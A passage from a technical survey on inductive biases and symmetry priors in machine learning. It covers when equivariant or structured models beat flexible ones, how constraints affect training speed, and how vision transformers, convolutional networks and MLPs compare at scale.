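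$$n^* = \frac{f - s}{b}.$$

With $b = 0.02$, $s = 10$ and $f = 500$, the crossover comes at $490/0.02 = 24{,}500$ examples.

| Training examples | Structured error | Flexible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0300 | 0.5000 |
| 24,500 | 0.0204 | 0.0204 |
| 100,000 | 0.0201 | 0.0050 |

The structured model's error is about 17 times lower than the flexible model's with 1,000 examples, but four times higher with 100,000. At that point, more data will hardly reduce the structured model's error, because nearly all of it is $b$.

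If $b$ is zero, the curves never cross, and the structured model's error is 50 times lower at every dataset size. Any $b$ above zero eventually produces a crossover, but reaching it may take more data than anyone will have, in which case the structured model is the better choice even though its prior is false. With $b = 0.00002$, for example, the crossover comes at 24.5 million examples.

Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, analyse a case in which this formula follows from the mathematics. A linear layer turns a ring of $d$ numbers into another ring of $d$ numbers. A fully connected layer has $d^2$ weights, and a convolution has $d$. The true map is a convolution plus a component of size $\varepsilon$ that breaks the shift symmetry. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, each weight adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected error, so $f = \sigma^2 d^2$, $s = \sigma^2 d$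 and $b = \varepsilon^2$. The crossover is then

$$n^* = \frac{\sigma^2 d(d-1)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

and halving the asymmetry makes it four times larger. In simulations with $d = 12$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the formula predicts 3,300 examples for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the measured crossover was 3,357. For $\varepsilon = 0.4$ the numbers are 206 and 224. The prediction is less accurate for very small samples, where terms that the formula leaves out start to matter. The crossover also appeared in nonlinear networks with two layers. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the shift-symmetric network had the lower error with 800 examples (0.024 against 0.032) and the higher error with 3,200 (0.023 against 0.011). Four times as much data had barely improved it.

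Such crossovers also occur with assumptions other than symmetry. Naive Bayes is a classification method that assumes an input's features are independent within each class, which is rarely true. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) recounts Ng and Jordan's 2001 proof that logistic regression, which does not make this assumption, has lower error in the limit of large samples but approaches its limiting error much more slowly. Naive Bayes should therefore have lower error only on small samples, according to *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025). For photographs, only experiments can locate the crossover between convolutional networks and more flexible ones.

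The trade-off also applies to averaging a finished estimate over a symmetry group. Elesedy and Zaidi showed that this can only help when the truth is symmetric. Nembé (2026), in *Equivariance, Curvature and Symmetry in Functional Covariance Estimation*, drops that condition for estimates of how a curve's values at different times vary together. Write $C$ for the truth, $\hat C$ for the estimate and $P$ for averaging over the group. The reduction in squared error is exactly

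$$\lVert (I-P)(\hat C - C)\rVert^2 - \lVert (I-P)\,C\rVert^2 ,$$

which is the asymmetric part of the estimation error minus the asymmetric part of the truth. As data accumulate, the estimation error shrinks and the asymmetry of the truth stays the same, so averaging eventually does harm.

### Where the unavoidable error comes from

Turning a printed 6 upside down makes it a 9. A rotation-invariant classifier must give both images the same label, so it gets at least one of them wrong. If sixes and nines each make up a tenth of the images, the classifier's overall error is at least 10%, however much data it is trained on.

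Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, turn this reasoning into a general lower bound. An orbit is a set of inputs that the transformations in a group turn into one another. An invariant classifier gives every input in an orbit the same label, so it does best by choosing the label with the most probability. For a finite set of inputs and a true labelling $f$, this means

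$$b \;\ge\; \sum_{\text{orbits } O}\ \min_{y}\ P\big(x \in O \text{ and } f(x) \neq y\big).$$

If an orbit contains two inputs with different labels and probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, an invariant classifier must give both the same label, so its error rate is at least 0.3. A model that can represent every invariant function can reach this bound. When the output is a number, the best prediction for an orbit is the average of its true values, so the unavoidable squared error is the variance within orbits. When the output should rotate with the input, the same calculation applies after rotating each true value back to a common orientation.

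Some false symmetries don't cause such errors. Wang and colleagues distinguish three relations between a model's symmetry and the true rule, and define them separately for each input and transformation.

| Type of equivariance | What happens to the transformed input | Printed digit turned by 180° |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It occurs in the data, and the true answer changes as the model assumes | 0 and 8 |
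| Incorrect | It occurs in the data, but the true answer does not change as the model assumes | 6 and 9 |
| Extrinsic | It never occurs in the data | 4 |

A single task can involve all three. Wang and colleagues trained a network that was invariant to quarter turns and mirror images. It classified 92.5% of printed digits correctly, against 96.6% for an ordinary convolutional network. Almost all of the loss came from the sixes and nines, of which it got 63% and 76% right. The overall result is slightly above the theoretical ceiling of 90%, probably because a rotated 9 differs a little from a 6 in some fonts. On handwritten digits, the invariant network also lost accuracy on twos, getting 91.8% right against 98.6% for the ordinary network, because a mirrored handwritten 2 can look like a 5.

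The bound also predicted how well a simulated robot would perform with a mirror-symmetric control network. In some trials the robot had to stack a triangle on a cube, which works equally well mirrored, and in the rest it had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, which fails if mirrored. If a proportion $c$ of the trials involve stacking, the success rate can be at most $0.5 + 0.5c$, and the measured rates were close to this maximum.

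### False symmetries on inputs that never occur

A rotation-invariant network has to label an upside-down 4 as a 4. If no upside-down fours ever appear, this requirement causes no errors. It can even help, because it rules out many candidate rules while still allowing every labelling of the upright fours. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) introduced the three types and concludes that an extrinsic symmetry may help a network learn, whereas an incorrect one is "necessarily detrimental". The claim about incorrect symmetries is too strong for small datasets, because below the crossover size a model with an incorrect symmetry can have the lower error.

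Real datasets often contain objects mostly in one orientation. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) measured this kind of asymmetry and found a lot of it in every benchmark dataset it examined. Yet training on rotated copies clearly reduced test performance on only one of them, ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional object models. Some molecular datasets store nearly all their molecules in a standard orientation, and models with built-in rotation symmetry still did better on them. The paper does not explain why.

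An extrinsic symmetry can also hurt performance. Wang and colleagues placed two classes of points at different heights, each arranged in a spiral. An unconstrained network could separate them with a horizontal plane. A network invariant to flipping the vertical axis could not tell the two heights apart, so it had to learn a winding boundary between the spirals, and its accuracy dropped. In a robot sorting task, the left and right sides of the workspace had different shades of grey. The mirror-symmetric network had to learn these shades to tell the sides apart, and it succeeded 71.5% of the time, against 99.5% for an ordinary network. In the simple model, an extrinsic symmetry leaves $b$ at zero for a sufficiently expressive network, but it can make $s$ larger than $f$.

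### Approximate and partial symmetry

Many symmetries hold only within limits. A 6 is still a 6 when tilted by 20 degrees, though not by 180. Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, describe such cases with two numbers. One is $\lambda$, the fraction of the group's transformations that the model treats as symmetries. The other is $\varepsilon$, the most that its loss may change under any of them. For a finite group and enough data, their upper bound on the total error is, apart from constants and a term that depends on neither number,

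$$2\varepsilon + \max\!\big(C\lambda^{1/d_G} - \varepsilon,\ 0\big)^2 + \frac{C_1}{\sqrt{n\lambda}} ,$$

where $d_G$ is the dimension of the group and $C$ is larger when the true answer changes quickly with the input. The last term falls as $\lambda$ rises, because each example then counts for more. The middle term rises with $\lambda$, because the model has to include transformations that change the answer more.

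When $\varepsilon = 0$, a single value of $\lambda$ minimises the bound. If $d_G = 1$, this value is proportional to $n^{-1/5}$, so 32 times as much data halves the best amount of symmetry. This value only minimises an upper bound, and Petrache and Trivedi do not expect it to be accurate for any particular task. Their theory also leaves out some important groups, including the group of all reorderings of a list.

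Building in part of a symmetry can be a poor compromise. Mohammad and colleagues also studied layers that treat only some shifts as symmetries, such as shifts by three positions in a ring of twelve. When the asymmetry has no structure, the expected error is approximately linear in $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of shifts the layer respects. A straight line is lowest at one of its ends, so the best layer respects either all shifts or none. In 60 simulated combinations of sample size and asymmetry, a partly symmetric layer was never the best.

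The result changed when the true map nearly respected shifts by three positions. The full convolution was then best up to about 50 examples, the partly symmetric layer from 80 to 2,500, and the fully connected layer from 5,000. The crossover formula, applied to each neighbouring pair of layers, predicts changes at about 49 and 4,200 examples. The bound of Petrache and Trivedi probably favours a partial symmetry for a similar reason. They assume that the true answer varies smoothly, so small transformations do less damage than large ones, which gives the asymmetry a structure that a model can exploit.

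Data augmentation involves the same trade-off. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) shows that training on transformed copies of the data that are only approximately valid reduces the variance of an estimate but adds bias. As the sample size $n$ grows, the variance reduction shrinks as $1/n$ while the bias remains.

When it is unclear which symmetry holds, assuming too little is safer than assuming too much. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) averaged the predictions of each of twenty trained models over nine symmetry groups. Groups that contained only some of the true symmetries did no harm and gave part of the benefit. Groups that mixed cases with different labels lowered accuracy, so labelled validation data can reveal the mistake.

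These results mostly concern new samples from the same source as the training data. A partly false symmetry can help more when the new inputs have unfamiliar orientations. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) trained models on a limited range of orientations to predict the next state of a simulated world, then made that world progressively less symmetric under rotation. On unseen orientations, the equivariant model's error rose but stayed below the unconstrained model's, even when the symmetry was more than 50% broken. However, the unconstrained model was not trained on rotated copies of the data, and such training would have narrowed the gap.

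### An experiment with the wrong angle

A structured model might do well simply because any restriction helps when data is scarce. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tests this with a task whose symmetry is known exactly. Each input is a point in a flat ring, and its label depends on its direction $\theta$: yes if $\cos(n\theta) > 0$ and no otherwise. The yes regions form $n$ petals, and turning the picture by $360/n$ degrees changes nothing. Adly used seven values of $n$ between 1 and 12, added 5% label noise, and trained five models built on the same network of 1,185 parameters:

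- The correct-angle model averages the network's output over $n$ copies of the point, turned by multiples of $360/n$ degrees.
- The wrong-angle model does the same with turns only 0.7 times as large.
- The augmented model trains on the average over correctly rotated copies but uses a single copy at test time.
- The regularised model uses no rotations and has a penalty on large weights.
- The unconstrained model has neither rotations nor a penalty.

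The table gives the smallest training set size at which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. Adly tried sizes from 50 to 6,400, doubling each time. With one or two petals, all five models needed the same number of training examples.

| Petals | Correct angle | Unconstrained | Wrong angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
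| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | Not reached |

With twelve petals, the correct symmetry reduced the data needed by a factor of 16, compared with the theoretical factor of 12. Across the whole series, Adly estimated a slope of 1.28 for the logarithm of this reduction factor against the logarithm of $n$, where the theory predicts a slope of 1.

This estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.92 to 2.05, but that accounts only for the choice of petal numbers. A smaller rerun gave a slope of only 0.47 and a twofold advantage at twelve petals. Its interval, which also accounts for differences between training runs, goes from −0.63 to 1.72 and so includes zero. Another rerun with more closely spaced training sizes gave a slope of −0.82, with an interval too wide to show whether the slope is positive or negative. Adly also chose this measure after seeing the first results and calls the study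 exploratory. The study supports the claim that the correct symmetry saves data on this task, but it does not establish a particular rate.

The wrong-angle model needed between four and sixteen times as much data as the unconstrained one, and with twelve petals it never reached the target. Adly concludes that a misaligned constraint is worse than none and cites an interval of 0.79 to 3.26, which excludes zero, but that interval compares the wrong-angle model with the correct-angle one. The slope against the unconstrained model is −0.77, with an interval from −1.93 to 1.48, which includes zero. A slope is a poor test of this claim because a constant fourfold disadvantage would give a slope of zero. The sample sizes are more direct evidence. The wrong-angle model needed more data at every petal count from three upwards, although each result depends on only five runs.

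The wrong angle probably does so much harm because the model's rotated copies mostly cancel when averaged. With three petals, the model turns its copies by multiples of 84 degrees instead of 120. If the network outputs the ideal wave $\cos 3\theta$, the average of the three copies is a wave only 13% as high. The regularised model also did no better than the unconstrained one, so restriction alone does not explain the benefit of the correct angle.

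The augmented model failed to reach 80% at any training size with three or more petals. When Adly also averaged its predictions over the rotations at test time, it matched the correct-angle model exactly at every stage of training in all 245 pairs of runs, because the two models then perform the same calculation. This equivalence depends on averaging the final output and would not hold for networks whose inner layers are also equivariant. The failure without test-time averaging is weak evidence against ordinary augmentation, which scores each rotated copy separately. Adly's training procedure scored only the average, so it did not train the network to get each copy right.

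### When weight sharing discards position

*An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution* (Liu, Lehman and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task for which weight sharing is a poor assumption. A network receives a pair of coordinates and has to light up the matching pixel on a 64 by 64 grid. After training on a random 80% of the dataset's 3,136 positions, the best convolutional network got only 86% of the rest right, although every test pixel had training pixels close by. After training on three quadrants of the grid, convolutional networks got almost nothing right in the fourth.

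Their remedy, CoordConv, gives the convolution two extra input channels containing each pixel's row and column number. The filters still share their weights but can now respond to position. A CoordConv network with about 7,500 parameters solved both versions perfectly after 10 to 20 seconds of training, while the 86% result had taken more than an hour and about 200,000 parameters. If training sets the weights on the coordinates to zero, the layer becomes an ordinary convolution, so CoordConv makes the shift symmetry optional.

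How much ignoring position hurts performance depends on the task. Adding a CoordConv layer to a standard network for ImageNet photographs raised accuracy by a statistically insignificant 0.04 percentage points, as expected when the label rarely depends on where the object is. For agents that learned to play nine Atari games, adding the layer improved results on six and made them slightly worse on one.

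Ordinary convolutional networks also recover some information about absolute position by themselves. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, found a surprising amount of it in commonly used networks. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, traced it to the border of zeros that these networks add around an image. Without this border, the networks could not encode position. Position information improved performance on some tasks and reduced it on others.

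An architecture can also have a symmetry its designer did not intend. Hume, Bamberger and Bronstein (2026), in *Symmetry Slippage in Equivariant ML*, give the example of a network that receives two arrows in a plane and should ignore rotations. It uses only the arrows' lengths and their dot product, which rotation does not change. Reflection does not change them either, so the network cannot distinguish a second arrow pointing to the left of the first from one pointing to the right. On a target that depends on this difference, the trained network was correct on one side and had the wrong sign on the other. Adding the signed area between the arrows as an input fixes the problem, because rotation leaves this area unchanged and reflection reverses its sign.

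## Does built-in structure make training faster?

A correct prior reduces the number of examples a model needs, but this does not settle how long training takes. Training speed can mean the number of passes over the data (epochs), the number of arithmetic operations, or the number of hours on a machine. The three are related by

$$\text{hours} = \frac{\text{epochs} \times \text{examples per epoch} \times \text{operations per example}}{\text{operations per hour}} .$$

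A structured model can need fewer epochs and fewer operations than a flexible one and still take longer to train. Suppose the structured model converges in 10 epochs and the flexible one needs 200 on the same data. If the structured model performs eight times as many operations per example, it still performs only 40% as many in total. But if those operations suit the chip badly and run at a third of the speed of the flexible model's, training takes 20% longer.

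### What one training step teaches

A correct symmetry can reduce the number of epochs because each gradient step on an example also covers every transformed copy of it. Suppose a model $f_w$ is invariant for every setting of its weights $w$. Its loss $\ell$ on a transformed copy $gx$ is then the same function of the weights as its loss on the original $x$, so the gradients are equal:

$$\nabla_w\, \ell\big(f_w(gx), y\big) = \nabla_w\, \ell\big(f_w(x), y\big).$$

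Training a mirror-invariant model on a picture of a tissue slide updates it exactly as training on the mirror image would. A flexible model gets a different gradient from each image, so it has to train on both. *MASkillBlender* (2026) proves similarly that, for teams of humanoid robots that share one decision rule and one reward, reordering the robots in a recorded situation doesn't change the gradient.

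Built-in structure usually reduces training by a smaller factor than the number of copies, because a flexible model that trains on one example also improves somewhat on similar ones, such as the same picture moved by one pixel.

The amount of computation in each training step depends on which prior is built in. Locality reduces it because each output takes fewer multiplications. Weight sharing does not reduce it further, because the network still has to apply the shared weights at every position.

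Training steps usually take more computation when the built-in symmetry group is larger, as Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) explain in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*. One common design keeps a separate version of its features for every transformation in the group, so its computation grows with the group's size. Networks that respect all rotations in three dimensions often work with vectors and tensors and combine them through special products. These products usually take more computation and fit poorly with the dense matrix multiplication that chips run most efficiently.

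### Galaxies with a preferred direction

Tröster, Mirkovic and colleagues (2026), in *VELOCITYFORMER*, counted epochs on the task of inferring how fast galaxies are moving from a map of their positions. Gravity works the same way in every direction, so rotating the map should rotate the velocities by the same amount. However, astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from the shift in the colour of its light, and the galaxy's own motion towards or away from us changes that shift, which distorts the map along the line of sight.

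Velocityformer is a graph transformer designed for galaxy data whose rotational symmetry holds only around the line of sight. It adds each galaxy's line-of-sight coordinate to a fully rotation-equivariant network as a number that does not change under rotation, so the network can treat that direction differently from the others.

Tröster and colleagues cut each simulated box of the universe into 2,744 smaller ones with about 100 galaxies each, so four boxes give about 11,000 training samples. They compared Velocityformer with four baselines. Linear theory is the standard physical approximation, and all the learned models also receive its estimate as an input. The transformer treats the galaxies as an unordered set and has no built-in geometry. The graph network passes messages between neighbouring galaxies. The U-Net is a convolutional network that works on a grid of galaxy densities. The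 table shows the correlation between predicted and true velocities along the line of sight.

| Model | 4 boxes | 38 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear theory | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| U-Net | 0.708 | 0.734 |
| Graph network | 0.718 | 0.738 |
| Transformer | 0.721 | 0.753 |
| Velocityformer, no rotation symmetry | 0.643 | 0.688 |
| Velocityformer, full rotation symmetry | 0.728 | 0.765 |
| Velocityformer, remaining symmetry | 0.741 | 0.779 |

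Velocityformer converged in 10 to 100 times fewer epochs than the transformer and the graph network, and reached a lower error. The U-Net needed about as few epochs as Velocityformer, possibly because convolution gives it part of the symmetry, but its final error was higher. Converging in few epochs therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned well.

The saving in data was also a factor of 10 to 100. Tröster and colleagues measured it during a single pass over 3,800 boxes, in which every sample was new, so the number of samples used also measured training progress. The saving is therefore not independent evidence that the final model needs less data. There is more direct evidence in the accuracy of Velocityformer with 4 boxes (0.741), which was almost as high as that of the transformer with 38 (0.753).

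The paper does not show that the equivariant models take fewer hours to train. They take significantly longer per sample, especially compared with the highly optimised transformer. Tröster and colleagues attribute this mostly to less mature software and expect the gap to shrink. A model that needs a tenth as many epochs still saves time if each epoch takes less than 10 times as long.

The version of Velocityformer with no rotation symmetry did worse than the plain transformer, so it is a poor stand-in for a flexible model. The comparison between full and remaining symmetry is more informative. With 4 boxes, full symmetry gave a mean squared error 4% higher than remaining symmetry, but with 38 boxes the difference was less than 1%. This may be because the distortions reveal the line of sight, so a fully symmetric network can learn to recognise the direction if it has enough examples.

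### Agents that ignore the order of their inputs

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards its own actions bring rather than from a fixed dataset, so researchers usually measure training speed by counting steps or episodes in the environment. Many agents receive a list of objects or sensor readings, so permutation invariance is a natural prior to try.

Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, built permutation-invariant agents, in which copies of one small network each process a single input and an attention layer combines the results. In a task where the agent moves a cart to swing a pole upright, their agent scored 472 on average, against 593 for an ordinary fully connected network. When they shuffled the five inputs, their agent scored 471 and the ordinary network 38.

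This experiment measures robustness rather than training speed. Tang and Ha trained the agent for 14,000 rounds of 4,096 episodes each, and they note that they did not choose these settings for sample efficiency. There is also little reason to expect this prior to save data on the task, because the cart's position and the pole's angle are not interchangeable, so the agent has to spend the start of every episode working out which input is which.

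Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sensory Neurons*, report much faster training for agents of this kind, but their baseline is Tang and Ha's network. Both agents ignore order, so the improvement comes from a change to the attention formula and doesn't show whether the prior speeds up training. The size of the improvement also depends on how speed is measured. On a car-racing task, the number of training iterations fell from 4,000 to 700, a factor of 5.7, but the time fell from 73 days to 25, a factor of only 2.9, because each iteration took about twice as long. *SPECTra* (2025) recounts another result with the same baseline problem, in which a multi-agent design called HPN outperformed Deep Sets, self-attention and graph networks. Those baselines can also ignore order, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior.

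The prior should help more when the elements really are interchangeable. If each of 20 identical agents can be in one of five states, there are about 95 trillion ordered combinations, but only 10,626 if only the number of agents in each state matters. *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the space of networks to search grows only polynomially with the number of agents when the networks are permutation invariant.

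Two experiments compared networks that had built-in structure with networks that lacked it. *PIC* (2019) made the critic, the network that estimates future reward, permutation-invariant. This critic outperformed conventional deep networks on a variety of multi-agent tasks. In *Invariant Control Strategies for Active Flow Control using Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a graph network controlling a fluid flow learned faster than a fully connected network and reached a higher final reward. The paper attributes this to the combination of invariance and weight sharing.

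In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) varied the network and the input separately. They trained agents on 13 Atari games for 10 million steps each. The agents received a list of the objects on the screen, with positions either absolute or relative to an anchor, usually the player's character. In the table, a score of 1 is about human level.

| Positions | Fully connected network | Transformer that ignores order |
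|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Relative | 0.77 | 1.10 |

With absolute positions, the order-blind transformer did worse than the fully connected network, and both did worse than a convolutional network trained on raw pixels, which scored 0.69. Relative positions add a different prior, invariance to shifts of the whole scene. This helped the transformer far more than the fully connected network, though both improved. It also adds very little computation, because it only requires subtracting the anchor's position and velocity from those of every object. The scores compare agents after equal amounts of training, so they do not show how much sooner an agent would reach a given score.

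### When the constraint blocks the way

The gradient argument shows that each step covers more examples, but not that the steps lead to a good solution. Lippmann and Hamprecht note that several research groups have found exactly equivariant networks hard to train at scale and sensitive to tuning.

An artificial loss with two weights, $s$ and $t$, shows how a constraint can cause this:

$$L(s,t) = (s^2 + t^2 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - s).$$

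Suppose the constraint is $t = 0$. The lowest point of the whole surface is at about $s = 1.06$ and $t = 0$, so the best solution satisfies the constraint. But if training starts at $s = -1$ and keeps $t$ at zero, it settles in a dip at $s = -0.93$, where the loss is 0.98. Training would have to pass through a loss of 1.53 to get from there to the lowest point.

If $t$ can vary, the loss can fall steadily from 1 at $s = -1$ to 0 at $s = 1$, because on the circle $s^2 + t^2 = 1$ it equals $(1-s)/2$. The dip is a minimum only along the line $t = 0$, and the surface slopes down on both sides of that line, so a small nudge away from it is enough for gradient descent to escape.

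Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, cite two studies that found that equivariant networks can stall during training at points that an unconstrained network could leave, even when the best solution is equivariant.

One remedy is to relax the constraint during training and restore it by the end. Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues did this in 2024 by adding an unconstrained layer alongside each equivariant one:

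$$f_{\text{relaxed}}(x) = f_{\text{equivariant}}(x) + \lambda\, f_{\text{free}}(x).$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ rises from zero to its maximum halfway through training and then returns to zero. The free layers then have no effect, and the network is exactly equivariant. The disadvantage is that training requires more computation. In a network that processes three-dimensional vectors, each free layer has nine times as many weights as the equivariant layer beside it.

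Michaeli and colleagues' cheaper method leaves the layers unchanged and adds a position signal $p$ to the input:

$$x' = x + \lambda \gamma p .$$

The signal does not rotate with the object, so the network is not equivariant while the signal is present. Training adjusts the strength $\gamma$, a penalty discourages large signals, and $\lambda$ falls to zero by the end of training.

They tested both methods on ModelNet40, a dataset of objects in 40 categories, and rotated the objects randomly in both training and testing. The network was VN-PointNet, a rotation-equivariant model for sets of points.

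| Training method | Accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint throughout | 67.5% | 27.6 |
| Free layers | 74.0% | 97.6 |
| Position signal | 79.6% | 27.9 |

After training, all three networks have the same architecture and can represent the same functions, so the differences in accuracy must come from training. The training loss also fell faster with the position signal than with either alternative. Michaeli and colleagues tuned extra settings for the two relaxed methods and reported each run's best validation accuracy. These choices may inflate the results somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a gap of 12 percentage points.

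The advantage persisted with less data. The position signal raised accuracy from 64.5% to 77.2% with 75% of the training set, and from 48.6% to 55.1% with 25%. It also helped with 50%. With three-quarters of the data, the relaxed network was about 10 points more accurate than the constrained one trained on all of it.

The timings depend heavily on the software and the machine. In the original 2024 experiments, an epoch took 80 seconds with free layers and 75 without them. In the rerun, an epoch took three and a half times as long with free layers as without them. Michaeli and colleagues suspect that fixed overheads such as loading data hid most of the extra time in the original measurements.

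It is still unclear why relaxation works. When Michaeli and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ and only reduced $\lambda$ on schedule, accuracy fell to 50.9%, well below the network that kept the constraint throughout training. When they let training adjust $\gamma$ without the schedule, accuracy was about 80%, even after they removed the signal. The gradual return to symmetry is therefore not the main cause of the improvement on this network.

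The gains elsewhere were much smaller. On ImageNet, the position signal raised the accuracy of a shift-invariant transformer from 70.6% to 71.1%. Part of that gain may have a different cause, because photographs are not exactly shift-symmetric. Accuracy was higher still, at 71.4%, when the signal was kept at test time, which leaves the shift-invariance prior soft.

These results contradict the claim that structure always speeds convergence. The random rotations in the ModelNet40 experiment make the symmetry exactly correct, yet VN-PointNet learned faster and better when it could temporarily violate that symmetry during training. The symmetry alone does not explain the difficulty, because relaxing it barely helped VN-DGCNN, another network with the same rotation symmetry. VN-DGCNN reached 88.3% on the same task with the constraint in force throughout, and neither relaxation method improved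 on this by more than 0.3 percentage points.

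## Does enough image data replace the convolutional prior?

Convolutional networks dominated image recognition until about 2020. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) then introduced the vision transformer, which has far fewer built-in assumptions about images. It cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches, uses the same linear map to turn each patch into a vector, adds a position code to each vector and feeds the vectors to an ordinary transformer. At the start of training, the position codes contain no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn this from data.

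Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained their networks on a large general collection of labelled images, then fine-tuned them by continuing the training on the dataset of interest. The table shows the accuracy of two vision transformers on ImageNet after fine-tuning.

| Pretraining images | 86 million parameters | 307 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million (ImageNet-21k) | 84.0% | 85.2% |
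| 303 million (JFT-300M) | 84.2% | 87.1% |

With 1.3 million images, the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one, and large ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, beat both. With the bigger collections, the transformers overtook the ResNets.

These collections differ in content as well as size, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also pretrained on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million images from JFT-300M, a private Google collection. They then froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to its outputs using a few labelled images per class. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed after 9 million images, but better after 90 million or more. A larger pair showed the same pattern. The paper plots these accuracies without listing them, but the transformers must have overtaken the ResNets somewhere between 9 and 90 million images. They might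 have done so with fewer images under other training settings. The transformers overfitted the small subsets more, fitting the training images without generalising, and the only extra measure against this was stopping training early.

The next table shows accuracy after pretraining on all of JFT-300M and fine-tuning on ImageNet. One exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. In the hybrids, a ResNet processes the image before the transformer does.

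| Network | Type | Pretraining exaFLOPs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 50 | 77.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | Transformer | 55 | 80.7% |
| ResNet50 + ViT-B/32 | Hybrid | 106 | 84.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 224 | 84.2% |
| ResNet152x2 | Convolutional | 1,126 | 85.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 1,567 | 87.1% |
| ResNet50 + ViT-L/16 | Hybrid | 1,668 | 87.1% |

The transformers needed two to four times less computation than the ResNets to reach the same average accuracy on five datasets. Adding convolutions helped the small transformers but made no difference to the large ones. The trained transformers had learned part of the convolutional prior. Neighbouring patches had similar position codes, and some attention heads in the early layers used only nearby patches. This local attention was weaker in the hybrids, where a ResNet had already combined neighbouring pixels before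 the transformer processed them.

### Convolutional networks at the same scale

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) argue in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* that many papers compared vision transformers with weak convolutional baselines such as ResNet, a design that was already five years old in 2020. They pretrained NFNets, a newer family of purely convolutional networks, on about 4 billion labelled images and compared the results with published ones for transformers pretrained on about 3 billion. The training times are in core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, and those for the transformers are estimates.

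| Network | Type | Core-hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A change to the fine-tuning procedure raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. The network's loss on new images fell as a power law in pretraining compute, with no sign of levelling off. Any unavoidable error the convolutional prior causes on photographs must therefore be small.

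The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the pretraining collections differed and the NFNet software suited the TPU-v4 chip particularly well. ImageNet's labels also contain errors and ambiguities, which could hide a real difference between networks that are all about 90% accurate. Still, these results contradict the view that convolutional networks stop being competitive once data is plentiful. Smith and colleagues conclude, in agreement with Sutton, that data and computation matter most for any sensibly designed network.

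Even with 300 million images, the transformer's lead depended on which convolutional network it was compared with. The best transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues reached 88.6% after pretraining on JFT-300M, but *CoAtNet* (2021) lists an NFNet that reached 89.2% with the same collection. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) similarly reported that ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network combining design choices previously studied separately, competed well with the leading vision transformers of the time. The crossover between 9 and 90 million images therefore applies to ResNets and one transformer design, and transformers could need far more images to overtake other convolutional networks, or might never do so.

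### Fully connected networks with 12 million images

A vision transformer still processes every patch with the same weights. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, removed this weight sharing too and trained fully connected networks on images of 64 by 64 pixels. They pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which had about 12 million images after cleaning. All the networks in the table trained with data augmentation, such as random crops and mirror images.

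| Dataset | Fully connected, no pretraining | Fully connected, pretrained | ResNet18, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.4% | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 31.2% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet | 31.7% | 43.3% | 69.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the fully connected network needed pretraining on 12 million extra images to match a convolutional network trained on only 50,000. The pretrained network also had twice as many layers as the one without pretraining, but the added depth was a minor factor, since a pretrained network with the original depth reached 91.5% accuracy.

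Data alone did not make up for the missing prior. Without augmentation, the smaller pretrained network reached 69.9% on CIFAR-10, which is worse than training on CIFAR-10 alone with augmentation. Random crops move the object around the frame, so the network learns part of the shift symmetry that is built into a convolution. Even with random crops, it did not learn the symmetry fully. On ImageNet, where objects are often off-centre, averaging the predictions over 100 crops of each test image raised accuracy from 43.3% to 51.5%.

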